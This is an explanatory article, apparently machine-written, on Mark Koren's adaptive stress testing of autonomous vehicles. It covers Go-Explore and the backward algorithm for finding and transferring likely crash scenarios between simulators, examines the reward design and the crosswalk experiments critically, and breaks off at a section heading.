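# Mark Koren's use of Go-Explore and the backward algorithm in adaptive stress testing

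## Searching simulations for a system's most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding how an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, is most likely to fail. A search algorithm runs the system in a simulator many times. In each run, it chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in sensor readings, and it learns from the results which ones lead to a failure without being very improbable. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and co-authors introduced the method in 2015 to test software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

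Mark Koren completed his doctorate at Stanford University in 2021 under Kochenderfer's supervision, with a thesis on the method, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*. Its final contribution is the AST Toolbox, an open-source Python package that lets engineers connect ready-made search algorithms to their own simulators. The Stanford laboratory behind the toolbox has since built ASTRA-RL, which tests language models in a similar way. Two of Koren's papers are about problems with AST. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) addresses rewards that fail to guide the search towards a failure, and *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) addresses simulators that need too much computation to run many times.

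### Why the most likely failure

A tester might use simulation to find an example of a failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the total probability of failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues, including Koren, treat these as separate tasks with partly separate algorithms in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). AST is used to find the most likely failure.

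Finding a failure is often of little use, because a tester can nearly always force one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so an engineer learns nothing from it about the car under test. Ranking failures by probability moves such unlikely cases down the list.

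Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most likely failure also gives an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies only to individual failures. A thousand failures, each a little less likely than the most likely one, can add up to a large total likelihood, which AST does not try to measure. The bound also holds only if the search has found the global maximum, and Koren and his coauthors warn that AST can settle on a local one.

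Lee's team applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system now in airliners, and reported several categories of near mid-air collision to the developers. According to the preprint *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the results became part of the certification case for ACAS X.

### The solver and the simulator

In AST, the system being tested for failures is called the system under test. It runs in a simulator along with everything around it. A search algorithm, called the solver, searches for failures by choosing an action at each time step. Each action is a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. A rollout is one run from a starting point to a failure or the time limit, and the horizon is that time limit in steps.

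The simulator has to offer the solver only three functions:

- Initialize puts the simulation back to a given starting state.
- Step applies one action, moves the simulation forward by one time step, and returns the probability of that action and whether a failure has occurred.
- IsTerminal returns true once the rollout has reached a failure or the horizon.

The rest of the simulator can stay hidden, so the solver can treat it as a black box. This is useful for large commercial simulators, whose internal state is often hard or impossible to read. The solver can work without that state because its actions determine everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random. The same actions from the same start always lead to the same state, so a list of past actions can stand in for the state.

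The probabilities come from a model that the engineer supplies, so "most likely" in AST always means most likely under that model. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) was the first application of AST to cars. In its model, each disturbance follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors are exact. Koren and colleagues concede that a real pedestrian's behaviour would depend on the car's position and on whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

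### The ideal reward

Write s for the state of the simulation, a for an action and E for the set of states that count as failures. The aim is then to

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

that is, to find the most probable trajectory among those that end in failure.

AST hands this problem to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts its choices to make the sum of the rewards as large as possible. The rewards therefore have to add up to the right thing. In their 2021 paper Koren and colleagues use these:

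- 0 if the state is a failure;
- minus infinity if the horizon passes without a failure;
- log P(a_t | s_t), the logarithm of the action's probability, at every other step.

(The 2020 paper prints the last term with a minus sign, which would favour improbable actions; the 2021 form is the one that fits the aim.)

The logarithm turns the probability of a sequence of actions, which is a product, into a sum, the form reinforcement learning works with. For example, two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 together have probability 0.05. Their natural logs, about −0.69 and −2.30, add up to about −3.00, the log of 0.05. Because the logarithm increases with probability, the trajectory with the largest sum of logs is also the most probable. The infinite penalty makes even a very improbable failure score better than any rollout without one.

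### The crosswalk test

Both of Koren's papers test their methods on the same simple scenario. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour (about 11.2 metres per second) on a neighbourhood road with one lane in each direction, while one pedestrian tries to cross, and a collision counts as a failure. In the 2021 paper's basic version of the scenario, the car starts 55 metres away, and the pedestrian starts at the edge of the street, 1.9 metres from the centre of the car's lane, moving at 1 metre per second.

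In the usual set-up, the solver's action consists of six numbers. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, two are errors in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and two are errors in its measurement of their velocity. So the solver can cause a crash through the pedestrian's movements, faulty sensing, or both. A simple filter smooths the noisy measurements before they reach the driving controller.

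That controller is a modified version of the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle in a lane. The formula computes the car's acceleration from its desired speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the difference between their speeds. In the modified version, a pedestrian in the street takes the place of the vehicle in front, while a pedestrian on the kerb has no effect. A pedestrian in the street hardly moves along the road, so the speed difference is large and the car brakes hard.

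Koren and colleagues, who introduced the set-up, say the controller is "not a safe model", since it can fail to anticipate someone stepping quickly off the kerb. They wanted a controller in which AST could find failures. Counting every collision as a failure also caused a problem. In two of their three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for walking into the car's path, and those crashes didn't show how to improve the controller. The third was more useful because it showed that the controller didn't account for people approaching the kerb.

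### The reward in practice

No algorithm can learn much from a reward of minus infinity, and the papers also replace the log-probability with something simpler. The practical reward is

- 0 at a collision;
- −100,000 − 10,000 × (distance in metres between car and pedestrian) if the horizon passes without one;
- minus the Mahalanobis distance of the action from the expected action at every other step.

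The papers print the two constants as negative numbers in a formula that already subtracts them, but the AST Toolbox's source code for its example reward makes the signs clear. The 2020 paper gives the size of the distance penalty as 10,000 in its text and 1,000 in its table of settings. The distance term is a heuristic reward, an extra reward built from domain knowledge, and the user can switch it off.

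The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an action is, allowing for how much each of its components normally varies. For an action a, an expected action μ and a covariance matrix Σ it is

M(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

When the components vary independently, as they do here, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of each component's deviation divided by its standard deviation. By default, the toolbox gives the pedestrian's acceleration along the road a variance of 0.1, so its standard deviation is about 0.32. An acceleration of 1 metre per second squared in that direction, with everything else as expected, gives a distance of about 3.2.

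Koren and his co-authors call this distance a proxy for probability, and Anthony Corso and co-authors, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), say that it is "related to" the log-probability. The relation is looser than it sounds. For a Gaussian, the log-probability density equals a constant minus half the *square* of the Mahalanobis distance, whereas the reward subtracts the distance itself. The two can rank trajectories differently. Suppose that two failures take equally many steps, and that all their actions are as expected except the following:

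| | Unusual actions | Cost under the practical reward | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | one at distance 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Failure B | two at distance 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

The practical reward is higher for A, but B is nearly six times as probable, because the log-densities differ by half of 3.5. The printed formula is therefore biased towards one violent disturbance over several moderate ones, and a better score in these papers does not necessarily mean a more likely failure.

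Discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, causes a smaller distortion. Lee's team didn't use it, so that the rewards would sum to the log-likelihood. The 2020 paper uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a penalty at the fiftieth step counts for about 61% as much as the same penalty at the first. The 2021 paper uses a factor of 1, which means no discounting.

### How the reward leads away from failures

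A well-built system fails only when something unlikely happens, and usually only after several unlikely events in a row. The step reward penalises each of these events, and until the solver finds its first failure, it receives nothing to offset the penalties.

With the distance term switched off in the crosswalk example, every rollout without a crash ends with the same −100,000 penalty. These rollouts differ only in their step penalties, which are smallest when the pedestrian walks straight on and the sensors make no errors. A solver that learns from them therefore learns to do nothing unusual. The only reward for doing otherwise is avoiding the −100,000, which requires a complete sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash. Researchers call a reward sparse when informative signals are this rare, and they call the resulting task a hard-exploration problem.

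The distance term removes the difficulty, at least in the AST Toolbox's crosswalk example. The toolbox's *Tutorial* gives around −100 as the best total reward to expect, so the step penalties in a good failure add up to about 100. Ending the rollout with the pedestrian one centimetre nearer to the car raises the reward by the same amount. Early in training, the reward therefore strongly favours moving the pedestrian towards the car, and the solver soon finds collisions.

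Such a term is obvious for one car and one pedestrian, but Koren and Kochenderfer argue that it may be difficult or infeasible to construct for other systems. Even the obvious term is flawed, because it uses the distance at the end of the rollout. If the car narrowly misses the pedestrian and drives on at full speed for two seconds, it ends more than 20 metres away, so the near miss scores badly. In their 2020 paper, Koren and Kochenderfer use an algorithm called Go-Explore to look for failures without a distance term.

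### Two earlier solvers

Go-Explore had two predecessors in Koren's work. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of action sequences. At each branching point it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the average total reward that has followed the action so far, N(s) counts the visits to that point, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for actions with few trials, so MCTS keeps returning to neglected branches. From the edge of the tree it completes each rollout with random actions.

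The deep reinforcement learning (DRL) solver trains a neural network to choose the actions. The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the solver samples an action. After each batch of rollouts, an update makes the higher-scoring actions more probable. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) gave the solver a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps and needs only the previous action as input. This let the solver treat the simulator as a black box again, since the older network required the simulator's state as input.

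With the distance term switched on, DRL looked much stronger than MCTS. In the first crosswalk scenario of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, DRL reached a score of −62 with 800,000 calls to Step, while MCTS reached −131 with 491 million. But this comparison overstates DRL's advantage, because the MCTS call count is the average for one run multiplied by 100, to represent the effort of becoming confident in the result. Their claim that DRL needs under 1% of the calls also holds in only two of the three scenarios. In the other, where the pedestrian's expected path already leads to a collision, MCTS used 1.85 million calls after the same multiplication, or fewer than 20,000 per run.

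The 2019 comparison also had mixed results. The recurrent DRL solver found collisions from 30 of 32 starting conditions, and MCTS found them from 21. DRL's best failure scored higher than MCTS's (−125.5 against −145.8), but its average failure scored lower (−236 against −193).

### The price of a realistic simulator

Running hundreds of thousands of simulation steps is practical in a toy scene, but takes much longer in a high-fidelity simulator, which models the vehicle's dynamics and sensors in detail and runs the car's complete driving software. Engineers need that detail before they can trust a verdict on safety, and reinforcement learning may take thousands of training iterations to reach one. When Koren and colleagues used NVIDIA's driving simulator, DriveSim, in 2021, each step took roughly nine seconds. At that pace, the 800,000 calls of the first crosswalk experiment would take about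 twelve weeks for one scenario and one version of the software. Koren and colleagues therefore search for a failure in a faster, less detailed simulator first, then adapt it to the high-fidelity one with a training method called the backward algorithm.

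## How Go-Explore finds failures without a distance reward

Researchers at Uber's AI laboratory announced Go-Explore in November 2018 as a way to play two Atari games that most reinforcement learning algorithms had failed to play well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to complete several tasks in a row before the score changes, and random play may never find the right sequence. In Pitfall, many actions lose the player a few points, so most algorithms learn to stand still. AST without a distance term has both problems, because it gives no reward for progress towards the first crash and penalizes every unusual disturbance on the way there.

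Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) reported in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that Go-Explore averaged 35,410 points on Montezuma's Revenge using only the screen image, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier algorithm.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute the poor performance of earlier algorithms to two faults, which they call detachment and derailment. Detachment means losing track of a promising place. Suppose an algorithm earns a bonus for visiting new places and starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. It now has no record of where it left off in the west, and the path back offers no bonus because it is no longer new.

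Derailment is failing to return to a hard-to-reach place because the algorithm keeps taking random actions along the way. If the route takes 40 exact actions and the algorithm replaces 5% of its actions with random ones, it completes the route without a random action only about 13% of the time.

### The exploration phase

Go-Explore deals with both faults by storing the points it has reached. Each stored point is a cell, which also holds the actions that lead to it. The archive of cells starts with the initial state alone, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

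1. Pick a cell at random, with better odds for promising cells.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, in the simplest version by taking random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the rollout reached a known cell by a better route, store that route in place of the old one.

Go-Explore's exploration phase doesn't require a neural network. In the 2018 Atari work, a cell was a screen image shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels and eight shades of grey, so screens that looked nearly alike counted as one cell. A second phase uses the backward algorithm to train a network on the best trajectories found.

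The algorithm can carry out step 2 by restoring a saved copy of the simulator's state, replaying the stored actions from the start, or training a policy that steers back to the cell. Restoring is the fastest. On the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, Lehman and colleagues found it 45 times faster than replaying. Koren and Kochenderfer chose replay because a black-box simulator doesn't expose the state that a restore would need.

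Replay only works if the simulator is deterministic. If the simulator drew fresh sensor noise in every run, the same forty actions might end with the car braking in one run and driving on in the next, so the cell would no longer stand for a particular situation. AST avoids this because the solver chooses the noise, but any randomness outside the solver's control, such as variable timing in the driving software, would bring the problem back. Ecoffet and colleagues handle random environments with the third option, a return policy that needs its own training.

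Replay also uses simulation steps. Returning to a cell at step 40 takes 40 calls to Step before any exploring starts. This hardly matters in the crosswalk scene, but at DriveSim's nine seconds a step, the replay would take six minutes.

### Cells that ignore the simulator's state

The original algorithm identifies a cell by a compressed version of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer can't do that with a black box, so they use the time step t and the rounded action ã_t:

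index = hash([t, ã_t]),

where the hash function turns the pair into a key for looking up the cell. Two rollouts that apply similar disturbances at the same step therefore land in the same cell, whatever happened earlier.

This can put very different situations in the same cell. For example, two rollouts may both leave the pedestrian and the sensors undisturbed at step 20, but in one the pedestrian is still on the kerb, while in the other earlier disturbances have already put the pedestrian in front of the car. Both reach the same cell, which stores only one route, so the search may discard the more dangerous one.

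Go-Explore had a similar difficulty in Pitfall, where rooms in different places can look identical. The 2018 version found no reward there when it worked from the screen image, and Lehman's team thought the identical rooms were the reason. The choice of cells also mattered in Montezuma's Revenge, where the average final score rose from 43,791 to 1,731,645 when Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the player's position, room, level and keys instead of by the image. Koren and Kochenderfer did without that kind of help so that their method would need no knowledge of the system.

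How often cells merge depends on the rounding, which the 2020 paper does not specify. The AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.go_explore* contains a published version of the algorithm, though it may differ from the code used in the 2020 experiment. This version multiplies each of the action's six components by 1,000 and drops the decimals. If each component ranged from −1 to 1, it would have about 2,000 possible values, giving about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible cells at every time step. Random rollouts would almost never reach the same cell. This would solve the merging problem, but the archive would be little more than a list of every step simulated.

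The library also has an odd rule for replacing a stored route, comparing only the rewards from the latest step rather than the whole route. Before the end of a rollout, that reward depends on the action, and two routes share a cell only if their latest actions are almost the same. The comparison is therefore almost useless for judging which route is better.

### Choosing where to restart

Each cell gets a score, and the chance of restarting from it is its score divided by the total for all cells. One part of the score favours neglected cells. For each of three counts n, Koren and Kochenderfer compute

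CntScore = w × (1 / (n + 0.001))^0.5 + 0.00001.

The counts and their weights w are:

- how many times the search has chosen the cell as a starting point (0.10);
- how many times it has chosen the cell since that last led to a new or improved cell (0);
- how many times it has seen the cell (0.30).

The zero weight switches the second count off, apart from the negligible constant. The full score is

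CellScore = ScoreWeight × (1 + the sum of the three CntScores).

For Montezuma's Revenge, ScoreWeight depended on the game level a cell had reached. A crosswalk has no levels, so Koren and Kochenderfer substitute an estimate of the cell's value, v, which the search updates by

v ← v + ((r + γ v*) − v) / N.

Here r is the cell's reward, γ is the discount factor of 0.99, v* is the highest value among the cells that directly follow it, and N is the number of times the search has reached the cell. Each update then triggers an update of the preceding cell, and so on back to the start.

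They set ScoreWeight equal to v, intending cells with high values to be selected more often. But the rewards in AST are zero or negative, so the values are too. If two cells have equal counts and values of −25 and −50, dividing each value by the total of −75 gives selection probabilities of one third and two thirds, so the worse cell is selected twice as often.

The AST Toolbox code uses 1 / max(|v|, 1) instead, which restores the intended order. It also gives zero weight to any cell where a rollout has ended, since nothing is left to explore from there.

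With the library's formula, a cell with a value of −50 that the search has seen once and never chosen scores about 0.089. A cell with a value of −25 that the search has seen 9 times and chosen 4 times scores about 0.046. The search is therefore almost twice as likely to restart from the first cell, even though its value is worse.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from the cell never having been chosen. Once the search has restarted from the first cell, that cell's score drops to about 0.026 if its value stays the same. The count terms therefore work mainly as a bonus for cells that haven't been chosen yet. One rollout can add dozens of new cells but removes the bonus from only one, so most of the archive keeps it, and the cells' values determine how they rank against each other.

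In the library, though, a cell's value contains no information about failures. A cell at the end of a rollout keeps its initial value of 0, and the code passes back that value without the reward received there, so neither a collision nor the −100,000 penalty for missing one affects earlier cells. Their values reflect only the sum of the step penalties, which is smallest where the later disturbances were mild or few steps were left. The library's search therefore tends to restart late in a rollout.

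The formula in the paper would include the final reward. This makes little difference before the first failure, because with the distance term off, every rollout has ended with the same penalty. Until then, with or without the final reward, the search is close to "a biased random tree search", as Koren and Kochenderfer describe the exploration phase. It can find a failure without a reward that points towards one because it keeps extending old rollouts from many different points.

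### Three crosswalk scenarios

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with their two earlier solvers, MCTS and DRL, in three versions of the crosswalk test. Each solver ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. The results below are from before any refinement by the backward algorithm.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance term | on | off | off |
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
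| Horizon | 50 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| Length of a step | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.05 s |
| Solvers that found a failure, best first | DRL, MCTS, Go-Explore | MCTS, Go-Explore | Go-Explore |

In the easy scenario, the pedestrian and the car collide if every action is as expected, so the best possible total reward is 0. All three solvers found failures quickly. DRL kept improving through the 100 iterations and found the best failure, though its reward was still not close to 0. MCTS and Go-Explore barely improved on their first failures.

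The way the solvers pick actions probably explains this. Both tree searches draw actions uniformly at random from the permitted range, so violent disturbances come up as often as mild ones. DRL can shift its distribution towards milder actions once it has found a crash.

In the medium scenario, where failures require unlikely actions, DRL found none. MCTS and Go-Explore both found failures, and those from MCTS scored better. In the hard scenario, only Go-Explore found failures. Adjusted for the doubled number of steps, they scored about as well as its failures in the medium scenario.

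### What explains the differences

Koren and Kochenderfer conclude that DRL quickly loses its ability to find failures without a heuristic reward. This is plausible because the step penalties discourage unusual actions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Between the easy and medium scenarios, they switched off the distance term and also moved the pedestrian two metres further away. DRL might have failed from the new position even with the distance term on, or succeeded from the old position with it off, since ordinary behaviour already leads to a crash there. Testing both combinations would have separated the effects of the two changes.

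The paper's conflicting figures for the distance term also make the easy scenario harder to reproduce, but they don't affect the other two.

DRL also ran without an entropy bonus, a common addition to the reward that keeps a policy's actions varied. It is unclear whether an exploration bonus would have been enough. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, Ecoffet and colleagues gave a competing algorithm a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells. That algorithm never earned the task's reward in a billion frames of training, while Go-Explore found successful trajectories in a fiftieth as many.

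The medium and hard cases make a cleaner comparison. Both have the same starting positions, leave out the distance term, and use five-second rollouts. Only the number and length of the steps differ, so MCTS must have failed either because of that change or by chance.

Finer steps make a random search harder in two ways. The solver has twice as many actions to choose, and random pushes cancel out more. If the pedestrian's acceleration varies independently at each step with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, the total change in speed over five seconds has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres per second in the medium scenario but only 0.50 in the hard one. A purely random rollout therefore pushes the pedestrian less far off course. Go-Explore can save the state reached after a lucky stretch in the middle of a rollout and continue from there. MCTS has to grow its tree from the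 start, and it doesn't save the states that random actions reach beyond the tree's edge as places to restart.

Koren and Kochenderfer report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the result could be due to chance. They also don't include a baseline of purely random rollouts, which would have shown how much Go-Explore gains from returning to its cells. They don't test the value weighting separately either, although the AST Toolbox has a setting that turns it off.

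The size of the search is also unclear. If the batch of 500 counts simulation steps, each solver had 50,000 steps, a sixteenth of the 800,000 that DRL used in the first crosswalk experiment, and the hard scenario would have allowed half as many full-length rollouts as the medium one. If the batch counts rollouts, each solver had 2.5 million steps in the medium scenario and 5 million in the hard one.

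### Later work with guiding rewards

Some later researchers have kept a guiding reward and tried to build a better one. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, learned theirs from human judgements. They tested a driving controller on a simulated three-lane highway, where the solver (MCTS) chose actions for the eight nearest cars. Each car could change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on, which makes 390,625 combinations at every step. A Mahalanobis distance doesn't suit these actions, because "change lane left" has no obvious average or variance.

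People labelled states from sample runs as dangerous or safe, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict the labels. The network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes a state, so repeated answers have a mean μ and a variance σ². Until the rollout ends, the reward at each step is

(1 − σ²) β μ + σ² h,

where β is an adjustable weight and h is a hand-made measure using the distance to the car ahead. When the network's answers agree, its danger rating dominates. When they vary, the reward relies more on the distance.

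Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the failures by the share of time steps in which the car under test broke a published set of rules for safe driving. In one of two starting configurations, the median share rose from 21% with the distance measure alone to 32% with the learned reward. These failures contained more bad driving by the car, which makes them more useful to an engineer than a crash that no driver could have avoided. But the learned reward has no term for probability, so the search no longer looks for the most likely failure.

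Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) use far more domain knowledge in their method for testing ships. Their paper, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, cites both of Koren's methods among the available search strategies but uses neither. Their solver steers two ships by setting waypoints and tries to make them hit a third ship, whose collision avoidance system can respond to only one threat at a time.

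The solver receives 0 for a failure. If no failure occurs, it receives a penalty that grows with the final distance between the ships. During the run, it loses reward for sharp changes of course and gains reward for steering towards an interception. If a ship can no longer intercept, its reward depends on its closest approach so far. This partly corrects the flaw in the crosswalk reward, which ignored near misses that happened before the end.

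Sitorus and colleagues trained three learning algorithms five times each and tested every trained solver on 100 traffic situations. The algorithms caused collisions in an average of 66.8%, 65.2% and 51.8% of the situations. A version of the second algorithm with a recurrent network had the highest average, but the version without one did better in three of the five paired runs, with results from 58% to 71%. Because results vary this much between runs, running each solver only once, as in the crosswalk comparison, could easily rank two similar solvers in the wrong order.

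Sitorus and colleagues explain that a tree search that replays past actions can find failures from a given start, but they decided against it because they wanted a policy they could reuse in new traffic situations. Go-Explore's exploration phase has the same limitation, since it produces a list of actions for one starting point. Their reusable policy also had limits. When they changed the avoidance system to turn the ship to port instead of starboard, the collision rate fell from 68% to 19%. It recovered to 55% after ten million more training steps with both versions of the system.

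## How the backward algorithm improves a failure or moves it to another simulator

Go-Explore's exploration phase ends with a list of actions that leads to a crash. The crash is often needlessly violent because the search drew those actions at random. The backward algorithm starts from that list of actions. Koren and his co-authors used it in 2020 to find more probable versions of failures they had already found, and in 2021 to take failures from a fast simulator and reproduce them in a slow one.

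### Learning a task from its end

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, introduced the algorithm as a way to learn from one recorded success, called the expert demonstration. It trains a policy, here a neural network that chooses the actions, in four steps:

1. Put the simulator into the state it had near the end of the demonstration.
2. Run many rollouts from there with the policy choosing the actions, and update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
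3. Once enough rollouts score at least as well as the demonstration did from that point, move the start a little earlier.
4. Repeat until the policy succeeds from the very beginning.

For Montezuma's Revenge, "enough" meant 20% of the rollouts.

A toy problem that Salimans and Chen tested shows why this is easier than learning from the beginning. A walker on a cliff has two possible actions at each step, and the wrong one ends the attempt. If the path has ten steps, random actions complete it about once in 1,024 attempts. If the walker instead starts one step from the end, it needs two attempts on average to find the right action. When the start moves back another step, the walker has already learned the last action and again has only one to find, so all ten stages together take about 20 attempts. The attempts get longer as the start moves back, so the number of simulation steps grows with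 the square of the path's length, rather than exponentially as it does without the demonstration.

The backward algorithm uses the demonstration only for starting points. The policy is rewarded for its score, not for copying the demonstration, so it can outperform it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration scored 71,500 points and the trained policy scored 74,500. The policy collected more diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about.

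In AST, the improvement comes from random variation in the policy's actions. Suppose a solver has found a crash with four disturbances, which the practical reward penalizes by 6, 7, 5 and 8, for a total of −26. Training begins just before the fourth disturbance, and the policy samples a slightly different push in each rollout. Some pushes don't cause a crash and incur the −100,000 penalty, but others do, and one of these has a penalty of only 5. The update makes that milder push more likely, and the best total is now −23. Training then restarts just before the third disturbance, with the policy already having a good final push.

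The backward algorithm does not work reliably on every task. In OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen reported that some training runs on the game never converged. They also found no settings that worked for all of Pitfall or Gravitar, two other Atari games. The policy must act randomly enough to keep finding alternatives, but not so randomly that its mistakes stop it from finishing a long sequence of actions.

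### Refining a failure within one simulator

Salimans and Chen let the policy train from each starting point for as long as it needed, and their full run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. A safety tester may not have that much computing time. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore train for a small, fixed number of epochs at each step of the demonstration, where an epoch is one batch of rollouts followed by an update of the network. The starting point then moves back whether or not the policy has matched the demonstration, so the tester knows in advance how much computation the run will take.

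Salimans and Chen had also tried a fixed schedule, and found that adjusting the pace to the policy's success was crucial on difficult games. Moving on too early should do less harm in AST. In a deterministic simulator, a crash from a late start is already useful because the tester can add it to the demonstration's earlier actions to get a complete failure, whereas a game-playing policy that can handle only the second half of the game has failed at its task. The solver can keep the best failure from any stage, even if later stages go badly.

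Koren and Kochenderfer applied this refinement to every failure from their crosswalk comparison, using 100 iterations for each. If the start moves back one step at a time, that allows about two epochs per step for a 50-step failure and one per step for a 100-step failure.

All the failures improved:

- In the easy scenario, where the best possible reward is 0, the refined failures from MCTS and DRL both came very close to it. Go-Explore's failure improved a lot but still scored worse than DRL's had before refinement.
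- In the medium scenario, MCTS's refined failure scored better than Go-Explore's.
- In the hard scenario, refinement improved the failures from Go-Explore, the only solver that had found any.

The medium scenario gives the best evidence that the demonstration itself helps. The DRL solver found no failures there without the distance term. The backward algorithm used the same kind of network with the same settings, also without the distance term, and improved both failures it started from. Starting close to a crash gave the network informative rewards that it lacked when starting from the beginning.

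It is harder to judge how much better the method is than a longer run of the original search. Refinement used batches of 5,000, compared with 500 in the first search, so each refined failure took eleven times as much simulation in total as the unrefined one. Koren and Kochenderfer do not report results from running each original solver for 1,100 iterations, which would have used the same total. That comparison matters most for DRL in the easy scenario, where the solver was still improving when its 100 iterations ended. More time alone seems less likely to explain the gains for MCTS and Go-Explore, which had barely improved on their first failures.

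Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, claims only that the backward algorithm "can often be used" to make failures more likely. This depends on the practical reward, which doesn't always rank failures by probability.

Refinement also depends on the failure it starts from. Koren and Kochenderfer compare it to hill-climbing because it looks for a better trajectory among similar ones. If the most likely failure is a different kind, such as a sensor error when the demonstration shows a pedestrian stepping out suddenly, small variations may never lead to it. One remedy is to train on several demonstrations at once. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the backward algorithm that does this with a single policy, for Atari games and simulated robots. A tester could supply this version with failures from different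 solvers.

### Moving a failure to an expensive simulator

A failure found in a low-fidelity simulator may not occur in a high-fidelity one. The car may brake a little harder or detect the pedestrian a little sooner, and the same disturbances then produce a near miss. Koren and colleagues use the backward algorithm to find the changes that turn such a near miss back into a crash. The procedure has four stages:

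1. Run AST in the low-fidelity simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Convert the failure's actions into the form that the high-fidelity simulator takes.
3. Replay them there and record the states along the way. The replay doesn't have to end in a crash.
4. Train backward from the recorded states, in the high-fidelity simulator.

Converting a failure from one simulator to another can be simple. In one experiment, the low-fidelity simulator advanced half a second at a time and the high-fidelity one a tenth of a second, so Koren and colleagues repeated each action five times. Conversion is harder if the simulators accept different kinds of disturbance. For example, an error in a pedestrian's measured position has no exact equivalent in a simulator that models each beam of a laser scanner.

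Koren and colleagues changed several of the algorithm's rules to find a failure in as few steps of the computationally intensive simulator as possible.

**The starting point moves back along the demonstration as soon as any rollout fails.** Under the original rule, the policy must match the demonstration's score first, but that score may be a poor target in the new simulator. If the replay runs to the horizon without a crash, its total includes the −100,000 penalty, and the policy could match it with another harmless rollout that used milder disturbances. Requiring a failure avoids this. It also shortens training because the policy doesn't keep making each stage's failure more likely, but the result may be further from the most likely failure.

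If the solver reaches the maximum number of epochs for a starting point, it moves back to an earlier one even if it has found no failure, because some starting points leave no way to cause a crash. For example, if the car in the high-fidelity simulator has already stopped short of the crosswalk, more training from that moment is useless, but a start several steps earlier may still allow a collision.

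**After five consecutive moves without a failure, the solver rejects the candidate as spurious**, meaning the failure occurred only because the low-fidelity simulator was inaccurate. Without this rule, the solver would work through the whole demonstration, with longer and longer rollouts, looking for a crash that might be impossible. But five unsuccessful moves show only that the solver didn't find a crash within its limits, so it could also reject a real failure that needs a different disturbance early in the rollout.

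Training starts 10 steps before the end of the failure, and the starting point then moves back 4 steps at a time. One step lasts a tenth of a second, too little time for the solver to change the outcome much. Ten steps give it a full second, during which a car at the crosswalk test's initial speed covers about 11 metres. With these larger moves, a 50-step failure needs 11 starting points instead of 50, though the policy has four new actions to learn at each stage instead of one. The algorithm rejects a candidate that has not produced a crash by the time the start is about 30 steps from the end.

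Moving the start further back after an unsuccessful stage makes sense if the start was too late for a crash to be possible. If the policy only needed more practice, the move gives it a longer task before it has learned the shorter one. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), which trains language-model agents, moves the start back by a fixed amount, but only once the agent succeeds reliably from the current start. In *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the start can also move forward again after unsuccessful attempts, which matters when the moves are large. Without a rule for giving up, both approaches could use many computationally intensive steps on a spurious failure.

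The short rollouts reduce computation only if the simulator can save its state and return to it directly. Otherwise, the solver has to replay the earlier actions before every rollout, as in the black-box version of Go-Explore. The AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.envs package* documentation describes resets that restore a saved copy of the simulation.

### A fresh policy or a trained one

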